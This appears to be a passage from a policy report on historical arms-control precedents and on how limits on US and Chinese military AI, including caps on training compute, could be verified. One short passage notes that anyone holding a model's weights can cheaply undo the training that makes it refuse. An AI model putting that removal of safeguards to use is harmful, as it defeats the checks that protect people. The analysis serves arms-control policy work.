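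John F. Kennedy described the damage from the testing moratorium in the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), the text of a television address. The Soviets had held 30 tests of powerful, relatively light warheads, 14 of them in autumn 1961, while the United States had held 20 before the moratorium. The Soviets had gone from four tests behind to ten ahead. Kennedy said the autumn series had not given them nuclear superiority, but that another might if the United States stood still. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought the country would be safe without atmospheric tests for the time being.

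The moratorium therefore hurt the United States in some ways, but the country could still deter an attack. This history supports the guardrails argument most on readiness. Kennedy ruled out another "uninspected moratorium" because, he said, good scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never happen. A government that pauses work on a weapon has to pay people to stay ready, or accept a delay if its rival resumes.

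### Biological weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons, even for retaliation, and restricted American research to defence. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. He asked for nothing in return, and the United States destroyed its stocks by 1973.

Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), explains why Nixon thought he could give up biological weapons. Germs take days to make soldiers ill and can drift with the wind, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Biological weapons were also cheap enough for poorer countries to copy. Although secret American trials in the Pacific had suggested that a cloud of germs could cover a large area, the armed forces had no important mission that depended on biological weapons.

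The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in 1972, banned making or storing such weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the best evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

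This case strongly supports the claim that a rival may sign a limit, break it on a huge scale and hide the evidence for years. It does not show that the United States had lost a capability it needed. An American anthrax bomb would not have protected anyone from Soviet smallpox. Vaccines and detectors might have, and Nixon's policy allowed both. The United States could also still threaten nuclear retaliation, the deterrent Nixon had relied on from the start.

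Nixon's announcement was sincere, but Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed it. American intelligence may have contributed to their disbelief. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff described how double agents had fed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work.

### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

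On 27 September 1991, five weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. He would also take short-range nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. He invited Mikhail Gorbachev to do the same, and Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar pledges. By comparison, the treaty on long-range weapons that the two men had signed that July had taken nine years to negotiate.

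Susan Koch's study *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012) describes how quickly Bush's officials prepared the offer. The offer gave up little that the American military still wanted. With Soviet forces leaving Eastern Europe, the Army's nuclear shells would have landed on friendly or newly democratic countries, and the Navy had better uses for the space that nuclear weapons took up on its ships. Gorbachev had his own reasons to accept, since thousands of Soviet warheads were in republics moving toward independence. Moscow wanted those warheads back, and Bush also wanted them in safe hands.

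Neither side could inspect the other's withdrawals. In 2004 a senior State Department official expressed concern that Russia had not fully kept its pledges. A later State Department report found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Outsiders can't easily tell which view is right, because Russia has never published how many short-range warheads it kept. But the weapons in the other republics were back in Russia by mid-1992.

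Of the five cases, this is the best example of a rival quickly matching a one-sided step, but both governments also had their own reasons to take that step. The case is weak evidence of whether China would give up a weapon that the PLA wants for a war over Taiwan.

### Blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could burn an enemy soldier's retina. The Chinese state company Norinco was offering one for sale in 1995. On 1 September that year the American defense secretary, William Perry, prohibited the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to a treaty protocol that banned using or transferring such weapons. China joined it in 1998 and the United States in 2009, so for a decade the limit was legally binding on China but only a matter of policy for the United States.

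Countries gave up very little by accepting the ban. Their armies may still use lasers to aim, measure distances and dazzle, and the protocol does not forbid making or storing blinding lasers. No one inspects their stocks, but an army that used the weapons widely would struggle to hide it because doctors would see the injured. Disputes have been about lasers the ban does not cover. In 2018 the Pentagon accused Chinese personnel in Djibouti of pointing lasers at American aircraft and causing two minor eye injuries. China denied the accusation.

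Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite this ban because governments agreed to it before any army depended on the weapon. Agreement was easy because soldiers had other ways to disable an enemy, so demand for the weapon was low. Demand for military AI is higher, partly because jamming gives both the Pentagon and the PLA a strong reason to let drones find their own way to a target. The ban would be a closer precedent for banning one narrow use of AI that neither army much wants.

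### Missiles that destroy satellites

In November 2021 Russia blew up one of its own satellites with a missile and left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of this kind. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine, with nine abstentions, to call on all countries to make the same commitment. By 2024 more than three dozen had done so.

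China and Russia voted against the resolution. Chinese diplomats objected that it left the United States free to develop, own and use anti-satellite weapons, and they preferred the treaty on weapons in space that China and Russia had proposed. The objection has some force, because the United States was giving up tests of something it already knew it could do. The US Navy had destroyed a satellite in 2008, and the United States could still practise against targets that leave no lasting debris.

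Compliance with the US pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests is unusually easy to check, since many countries and companies can track the debris. Many governments without such missiles joined the pledge, but China and Russia, the two rivals it was most meant to influence, did not. China had last destroyed a satellite in 2007, well before the pledge, so its continued restraint would not prove that the pledge had worked. The United States lost little by making the pledge alone, and every country with satellites gains from having less debris in orbit.

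### Small steps that invite a reply

The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a method for such gestures in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Under his method, a government announces a small concession in advance, explains that it wants to reduce tension and invites its rival to respond in any way it likes. It carries out the concession on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing in return, and makes it easy for the rival to see. If the rival responds in kind, the next step can be larger. If the rival exploits the concession, the government resists firmly and then tries again. No step may weaken the government's ability to retaliate for a nuclear attack or to meet a conventional one.

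Osgood was therefore not proposing one-sided disarmament. His rules would exclude many of the limits that worry the Pentagon, such as requiring approval for every shot at an incoming missile.

Kennedy came close to trying the method a year later. In January 1963, he suspended underground tests during talks but kept the laboratories ready to resume them (Kennedy, 1963, *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada*). The talks failed. On 10 June, in a speech at American University, he called for better relations and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet press printed the speech, and Moscow stopped jamming Voice of America broadcasts. Within seven weeks of the speech, negotiators had agreed on a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

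In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a test of ideas like Osgood's and thought the results encouraging. But Khrushchev also had other motives. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments, and Burr and Montford report that Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman believed Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate China. The two sides also agreed to ban only tests that they could detect without inspectors, so underground testing continued.

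### When returning restraint pays

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied reciprocity by asking experts to write computer programs that played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) describes the results. A simple program called tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won both the first tournament, which had 14 entries, and the second, which had 62. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It never outscores its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it did well with cooperative programs and exploiters gained little from it.

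Axelrod found that such cooperation depends on the players expecting to meet again. In version A of the earlier game, each side gets 3 points if both limit themselves, 4 if it alone drops its limit and 1 if neither limits itself. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *w*. Against tit for tat, a side that always keeps its limit scores an average total of 3/(1 − *w*). A side that never does scores 4 once and then 1 per round, for an average total of 4 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the limit scores at least as well if *w* is one-third or more.

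That assumes the other side notices at once. If it takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheater gets 4 points *k* times before retaliation starts. Cheating then does better unless *w* to the power *k* is at least one-third. With one round a year and the 17 years between the Biological Weapons Convention and Pasechnik's defection, *w* would have to be at least about 94%. A government that saw a 10% chance each year of the contest ending would do better by cheating. The points are invented, but the calculation shows why slow detection can ruin an otherwise stable arrangement.

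If two tit-for-tat players cooperate and one defects by accident, they then take turns punishing each other, potentially without end. Axelrod suggested that a player might retaliate with slightly less than it received. An army that misread a software fault as a broken promise could start the same cycle of retaliation.

Tit for tat and Osgood's method both support going first when the risk of the opening step is acceptable, which the strong form of the guardrails argument rules out. Neither supports keeping every limit indefinitely while a rival ignores them.

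### Promising not to exploit a lead in AI

A country that gained an overwhelming lead in AI would be hard to punish for breaking a promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could still reassure a rival that is tempted to attack first. The United States would need to convince the rival that it would not use such a lead to threaten the rival's survival, which is a much larger promise than a limit on drones or targeting software.

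The paper describes two problems that make this promise harder to believe than the ones Nixon or Bush made. The "power shift" problem is that a country may become so much richer and stronger that a penalty that looks serious today would be trivial to it. The "type shift" problem is that a country's leaders, or their aims, may change. A rival might trust the current president but fear the next one, or fear how great power would change either of them.

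Suppose an aggressive government would gain 10 points by dominating its rival and lose 4 in reputation by breaking its word. It would still break its word, for a net gain of 6. Only a penalty of at least 10 would hold it back. Giving up the 4 points in advance, whatever happened later, would not deter it, because dominating its rival would still bring it 10. It would gladly accept that loss to avoid being attacked while it built its lead. In Kydd's model, a large enough sacrifice separates peaceful governments from hostile ones, but here the hostile government has even more reason than the peaceful one to make the sacrifice.

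*Demonstrating Restraint* therefore looks for penalties that would still matter after a country had gained the lead. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy them if the United States broke its promise. It would have to keep enough chips there for their loss to matter, and make sure it could not seize them back. More speculatively, engineers could build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. Each side would then have a motive to fool the sensors that detect an attack, either to unlock its own weapons or to keep its rival's locked. A weapon that works only inside a set area would be simpler, since it would only need to detect its own location.

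Other options are closer to ordinary policy. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, and the Pentagon could allow more oversight of secret AI weapons. AI companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Even these steps could backfire. If the Pentagon revised Directive 3000.09 as a gesture of restraint, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon had discovered a new capability and speed up its own work.

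The hardest thing for a country to demonstrate is that it has no AI that would help it dominate a rival. The rival would need to know that the systems it had seen could not or would not do so, and that no others existed in a hidden data centre. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.

According to the paper, reassurance has a better chance with a rival that is unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether the United States will gain one, or whether the United States would abuse it. Such a rival doesn't need complete proof. Several modest measures might reassure it enough that attacking would seem riskier than holding off, and they might need to last only until the rival caught up.

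## Can limits on military AI be verified?

Inspectors in either country could measure a drone, photograph its bomb racks and count its missiles without learning whether a person has to approve its attacks, because that depends on its software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024), a proposal for policing a ban on autonomous weapons, explains that armed forces would consider a software inspection far too intrusive. Even if they allowed one, their technicians could load a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

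An outsider learns little more by watching the weapon in action, because a strike that an officer approved looks the same from the ground as one that a computer chose. Much military AI also has civilian uses. A language model that helps a hospital sort its records can help an air force sort intercepted messages, and one data centre can run the model for both.

The American commission that called arms control of AI weapons unverifiable in 2021 also proposed, as Altmann notes, that the government look for technical ways to check future agreements. Most of the methods researchers have proposed rely on things that are easier to check than software, such as the record of an attack, the number of weapons or a building full of chips.

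### Showing enough without showing too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) is about why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though doing so could usually keep the same balance between them for less money. The common explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but a government can prove it is keeping a limit by giving the other side enough access to check.

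Coe and Vaynman argue that governments refuse this access because inspectors would learn more than whether the government is complying. A deal therefore needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side learns things that would give it an advantage in a war. If no amount of monitoring does both, the two sides go on arming even though both would prefer a deal.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of their examples. Inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons programme, and to question the office responsible for concealing such programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office ran his personal security, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to such sites. Senior American officials wrongly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

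Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of armies and air forces because it had so few supplies. The First Lord of the Admiralty did not want foreigners to see "the bareness of the cupboard". Limits on battleships were easier to check because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could monitor compliance without any country having to let inspectors in.

Washington and Beijing could easily mistake each other's refusal to allow inspections for a sign of cheating. An engineer who examined a Chinese targeting system to confirm that it waits for human approval might also learn which sensors it relies on and how to fool them. The PLA and the Pentagon would therefore both have reason to keep inspectors out, even if they were obeying the limit. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each side complied could help, but both governments would have to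 believe that the other's spies had not infiltrated it, as the CIA reportedly infiltrated the United Nations weapons inspection teams in Iraq.

### Technologies that resist agreements

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses and not others. It focuses on two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones, and it affects how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it affects how many other secrets inspectors would see.

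They tested this on 24 technologies. From about 1970, long-range missiles were easy to tell from space rockets and had few uses, and the superpowers agreed to limit them. Warships and aircraft are easy to recognise but have many uses, so states checked limits on them with their own intelligence or restricted where inspectors could go. Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But a visit to the plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments could accept intrusive inspections.

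Arms control has the worst prospects for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles and modern space technology all fall in this zone, and states have reached no agreement on any of them. Modern biotechnology does too, and its one agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated for years.

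Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979 show why such limits are hard to verify. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, since a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle would not be a weapon but struggled to prove it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to end up in the dead zone and think efforts to control it will face "insurmountable challenges". That forecast goes beyond their data, which exclude technologies that serve only as components of weapons or improve weapons' performance. Much of military AI fits that description. Their cases also show that a technology can become easier to control. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s partly because military missiles and space rockets looked so alike, but a few years later the two no longer looked so alike.

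Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies in the dead zone, governments may do better to limit behaviour than possession. But governments can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

### One warhead or three

The best-known Cold War inspections checked which weapons each side had, and they worked because inspectors had something physical to measure. In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

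The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the longer-range SS-25. Both travelled in sealed canisters on mobile launchers, and American negotiators worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three nuclear warheads and the SS-25 only one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, the two sides agreed that inspectors could hold a detector outside the canister and count the fast neutrons coming from it.

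In 1989 an American team took benchmark readings at one base for each type of missile. At later inspections, the Soviets had to open any canister whose reading differed from the benchmark by more than 50%. Inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open. Each country could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and both used all 60.

This method eased the trade-off between proof and secrecy, because a neutron count could distinguish one warhead from three without revealing how the SS-25 worked. An earlier American proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere" had not eased it. According to Coe and Vaynman, Washington realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive plants, and later proposed access to only one production facility. At Votkinsk, the Soviet site, Americans used a scanner to look inside departing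 railcars. The Federation of American Scientists records that the scanner began operating only after the two sides had changed the procedures to meet Soviet objections.

Destroying the missiles was easier to check. The Soviet Union had to eliminate 1,846 and the United States 846, and American inspectors watched every Soviet elimination in the first two years, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

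Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector, which let experts from both sides compare a reading with an agreed standard. Researchers are trying to predict a model's behavior from its internal calculations, but their methods do not yet give conclusive evidence. Even a perfect test result could go out of date, because an army can change what a drone does by sending it a file, which is not possible with the number of warheads on a missile.

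### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Verification can make cheating unattractive without catching every violation. In version A of the two-player game, a government that breaks a limit alone gets 4 points a year instead of 3 until its rival responds, and 1 point a year after that.

The condition for restraint has the same form as it did for tit for tat. If the rival takes *k* years to respond, keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating when *d*ᵏ ≥ 1/3, where *d* is today's value of a point received next year. *d* is lower when a country is more impatient or the contest is more likely to end soon.

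The table shows the lowest *d* at which this holds, along with the results if a lone cheat gets 3.1 or 10 points instead of 4.

| Years until the rival responds | Lone cheat gets 3.1 | Lone cheat gets 4 | Lone cheat gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Quick detection can therefore replace trust. If a government earns 4 points by cheating while its rival complies, then even one that values next year only half as much as this year will keep the limit if its rival responds within a year, but it will cheat if the response takes two years.

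Random inspections can deter cheating even when they miss most violations. If inspectors have the same chance each year of discovering a violation, and the rival responds the following year, a government does at least as well by keeping the limit as by breaking it when that chance is at least (1 − *d*)/(2*d*). If *d* is 0.8, the minimum chance is one in eight.

The delay *k* includes everything that happens before the rival responds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, recalls that a 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation matters and having countermeasures ready in time. A government can be slow at any of these. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends to keep honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it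 wants to protect the negotiating process. If so, better sensors would not shorten *k* by much.

The calculation also assumes that the cheater will still face its rival years later. If a secret violation could win a war over Taiwan in a few weeks, the threat of losing 2 points a year afterwards would not deter cheating.

### Sealed records of attacks

The most detailed proposal for autonomous weapons is to check after an attack whether a person controlled it. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) designed it in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled armed drones.

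Whenever an operator orders an attack, the control station saves what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The country that owns the weapon keeps this record. A computer turns the record into a short code called a hash. Changing even one bit of the record would produce a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.

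The station stores the hash and the time in a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to everyone. It sends the same hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also logs when the weapon fires. If the order came before the shot and the hash reached the weapon, a link existed between the station and the weapon at the time.

Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes. Months later, when the details no longer matter to the fighting, they can ask for the full record of an attack, recompute its hash and compare it with the one they collected. In his 2024 update, Altmann suggests choosing attacks at random or when something looks suspicious, such as a swarm reacting faster than a person could or splitting into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control.

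This design handles the trade-off between proof and secrecy unusually well. A spy who stole every hash would learn nothing useful about the weapons. Altmann also thinks it would be cheap, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks. The Senate committee's plan to make autonomous systems log how they selected targets would have given the Pentagon some of these records anyway.

The records could even show whether human approval was more than a formality. If an inspector saw that one officer had approved 200 targets in an hour, that would be better evidence of automation bias than any published about the war in Iran. But Gubrud and Altmann want commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. Officers who choose from Maven's target lists would often fail to meet that strict standard.

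A drone with terminal guidance could pass the check even under jamming, because its pilot has already picked the target. If a drone lost contact before anyone had picked a target, there would be no evidence of approval. For weapons that destroy themselves, Altmann proposes sending the data to the control station before the attack.

A country could still cheat by keeping some weapons off the register, claiming that it had lost a record in the fighting, or refusing to hand the record over. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record later, but not that the record was true in the first place. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. Altmann also says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

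The larger gap is in peacetime. A country could add a fully autonomous mode to its drones and never use it until a major war. Until then there would be no attacks to investigate, so *k* could be as long as the peace. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a militarily important autonomous weapon needs extensive testing, which is hard to hide on a large scale. Their later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, proposes routine inspections of the places where countries develop, test and store such weapons, along with ordinary intelligence gathering. These measures should help to catch a programme that flies hundreds of drones over a desert, but they would be less effective against one that tests mostly in simulation.

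### Counting weapons instead of reading their software

A treaty could avoid the software problem by limiting all armed vehicles without a crew, including those a person controls remotely. Gubrud and Altmann think a complete ban would be straightforward to check, since most such vehicles have no room for a crew. Inspectors could also look for bomb bays, guns and attachment points under the wings. But by 2024 around 40 countries had armed drones, and Altmann accepts that they will not give them up soon.

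A cap on the number of weapons is more realistic. Under the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, countries exchanged information about their tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons and let inspectors check it. The treaty restricted when and where inspectors could go, which protected other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe describe even narrower arrangements, such as the Korean armistice, which let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

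The United States and China could cap their numbers of large uncrewed warships, combat aircraft or space-based interceptors. They could also limit how many they keep within a certain distance of Taiwan. Each could check much of the other's compliance with satellites and ordinary intelligence. But a cap would also restrict drones that fire only with a person's approval, so both countries would give up more military capability than under a rule about autonomy.

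Small drones are much harder to count. They fit in warehouses and shipping containers, and they share many parts with civilian models. The Ukrainian company SkyFall can make 50,000 interceptors a month. A country with that capacity could double a declared stock of 50,000 in a month, so even with an accurate count, a rival would know little about how many drones it would face in a war.

Limits on range have a similar weakness. An aircraft's size and fuel tanks limit how far it can fly, but a workshop may be able to fit a small drone with a larger battery. A range limit is easiest to check for weapons that would need a visible redesign to exceed it.

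### Chips, data centres and training runs

Limits on the most powerful AI models can also be based on the hardware used to train them. Training such a model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). A few factories make nearly all of the best chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the computing power.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, describes an agreement based on these facts, drawing on a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues. Governments would prohibit training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power. They would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track production so that new chips went nowhere else. Monitoring equipment would check that nobody used the chips for prohibited training, and each country would let others verify that it was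 complying with these rules.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project propose something similar in "Plan A", which Gan summarises. The United States and China would make an agreement in 2029 and pause the development of frontier models in 2035. During the pause, both would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train models only in audited facilities.

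These checks have a good chance of catching a large training run in a declared data centre, but they are weaker against chips that inspectors don't know about. A government could smuggle chips, stockpile them before the agreement or put them in military data centres that it refuses to open. It could also divide the training among many small sites or tamper with the monitoring equipment. Barnett suggests several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and searching for unusual internet traffic between sites. If the two sides trusted none of the monitoring, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips had no power, but both sides would lose the benefits of using them.

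Better training methods would gradually undermine any threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable one in two years would take about 1,100 chips at the slower rate and three at the faster one. Barnett therefore also wants to restrict some AI research, but admits that this would be difficult to verify. Interviewing leading researchers might help while there are few of them, but not once AI systems can do the research.

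Limits on training also do nothing about models that already exist. A leading open model takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a portable drive, and a handful of chips can run it. No country could prove that it had deleted every copy. The Pentagon or the PLA could start using an existing model to pick targets without training anything large enough to cross the threshold. The image recognition in an attack drone also needs far less computing than a frontier model. Inspecting data centres therefore works well for checking a limit on the next generation of general AI, but is a poor check on most guardrails on military use.

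Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing power only for military AI, which would leave civilian companies free to grow. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but present this as a hypothesis for researchers to test. Enforcing their limit would also raise the problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe, because inspectors would have to know which of a data centre's customers was working for the military.

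### An agreement that wears out

Gan's paper, published in November 2026, looks at how long a pause on frontier AI could last if both sides kept building data centres. In the main example, one country starts six months behind the other. If the leader stopped advancing, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, rather than six, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

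At the start of the pause, the leader therefore has 12 months to discover a secret programme and restart its own. But computing power doubles every six months in the example, so a programme that starts later moves faster. If the follower started one year into the pause, it could catch up in 8.6 months, and if it started after two years, in 5.7 months. The leader's time to respond shrinks even though neither country has broken the agreement and the gap between their models has not changed.

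Gan then asks whether inspections could still deter cheating. In the example, each country gets 2.5 points from keeping the pause, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1 from an open race. If the other side has a 32% chance of discovering the cheating in time, the cheater can expect 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5 points, no better than complying. Keeping that 32% chance takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. After 18.9 months, the two countries would no longer think the agreement worth the monitoring it requires.

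Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while at double the cost neither country would sign. If the leader needed a month to restart its programme, the agreement would last only 14.8 months. An agreement would also be harder to reach between closer rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the original cost of monitoring the agreement could not begin.

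Gan chose these inputs as an illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, and they may be too optimistic. With a 32% chance of detection, a cheater would escape detection more than two times out of three, and a government that feared for its survival would want much better odds. The model includes the cost of running inspections but not the secrets that inspectors would learn. On the other hand, time to respond shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so an agreement that also slowed the construction of data centres should last longer.

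### Five limits compared

Nobody has yet tried most of these checks on military AI, so the ratings in the table are judgments based on the theories and proposals above.

| Limit | What a rival could check | How a party could cheat | Checkability | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only people may launch nuclear weapons | Public doctrine and some exercises, but not the command system | Build in a secret automatic mode | Very low | Small if its weapons would survive a first strike |
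| A person approves each strike | Sealed records, months later | Hide weapons, withhold records or save an autonomous mode for a major war | Low in peacetime, moderate afterwards | Large in a fast battle |
| Caps on autonomous weapons | Large ships, aircraft and interceptors, if the cap covers all armed uncrewed systems | Hide small drones or build more at short notice | High for large systems, low for small ones | Large if war is near |
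| No training runs above a threshold | Chip production, data centres and how they use their chips | Use hidden chips or many small sites | Fairly high now, but falling | Large if a lead in AI is decisive |
| Reporting accidents with military AI | Accidents that the rival also saw | Leave out accidents at home | Moderate for shared incidents, low for others | Small |

Inspectors are unlikely to see inside a nuclear command system, because anyone who could confirm that it can't act without a person might also learn how to disable it. Accident reports are easier to check when the accident involves the other country's ships or aircraft, since both countries will have their own radar tracks and video. If an American drone crashed into a Chinese patrol boat, China would know whether the American report was roughly true, but it would probably never hear about a similar accident on a test range in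 Nevada.

China has as much reason to doubt American claims as the United States has to doubt Chinese ones. Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, but the documents Washington publishes describe the rules for American weapons, not the software in them. China has no better way than the United States to tell whether a rival's drone waits for a person's approval before attacking, and the two governments' current statements on human control include no means of checking.

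During the Cold War, the United States pressed for inspections because it believed its openness put it at a disadvantage, while the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. With data centres, Washington might be the more reluctant side. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories of copying its model from outside the company, and American companies would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into their facilities. Chinese officials could fear that American inspectors would compile a target list of China's data centres or learn how many smuggled chips the centres held.

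Some limits can be worth having without any checks. Gubrud and Altmann list several bans that states regularly respect even though the agreements include no way to verify compliance, including those on blinding lasers, expanding bullets and weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. Armies gain little from these weapons. In the calculation above, a government that gets 3.1 points for cheating instead of 3 for complying will keep a limit even if its rival takes ten years to respond, as long as its *d* is at least 0.74. If a government that cheats alone gets only 2 points, as in version B, it has no reason to cheat when it expects its rival to comply, even if nobody would ever find out.

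Such limits have to rest on self-interest, because the embarrassment of breaking a promise may not be enough to make a government keep it. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that American voters would probably not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if breaking it seemed to benefit the country. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections.

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is the hardest of the five limits to verify. It may also need the least verification, as long as both countries trust their nuclear weapons to survive a first strike. Limits on American AI that tracks China's mobile launchers might therefore do more than any inspection to protect the promise.

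## What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

The promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches is also the two governments' oldest current commitment on military AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made it in Lima on 16 November 2024. In the American account, which Lonergan quotes, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The promise, like the nuclear provision in the fiscal 2025 defence act, does not rule out AI in early warning. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called the promise an important point of agreement, but saw signs that both countries were building AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems. The promise was a statement by two leaders, not a treaty, so it does not legally bind Donald Trump.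 His June memorandum appears to have rescinded the American policy that contained the same rule.

### From Beijing to the White House

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. He and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). A few days later the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said they had also agreed to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a short report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives no date or agenda for the dialogue. Specialists in DigiChina's forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the visit's new channels would achieve.

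The plan became more specific on September 20th, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York. The Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. The meeting was mainly about trade, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence at the end. Bessent and He already knew each other from trade talks, which probably helped. But neither runs a military, and public statements do not show what part the Pentagon or the PLA will play.

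Xi came to the White House four days later. He said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", and that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The governments then published separate lists of what they had agreed, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI. The table compares these passages and adds two later statements by Bessent.

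| Subject | American version | Chinese version | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, September | The countries "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue"; next exchange "by November 2026" | They agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; next exchange "in November 2026" | The name, and whether the dialogue already exists |
| Incident channel, September | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" | The name |
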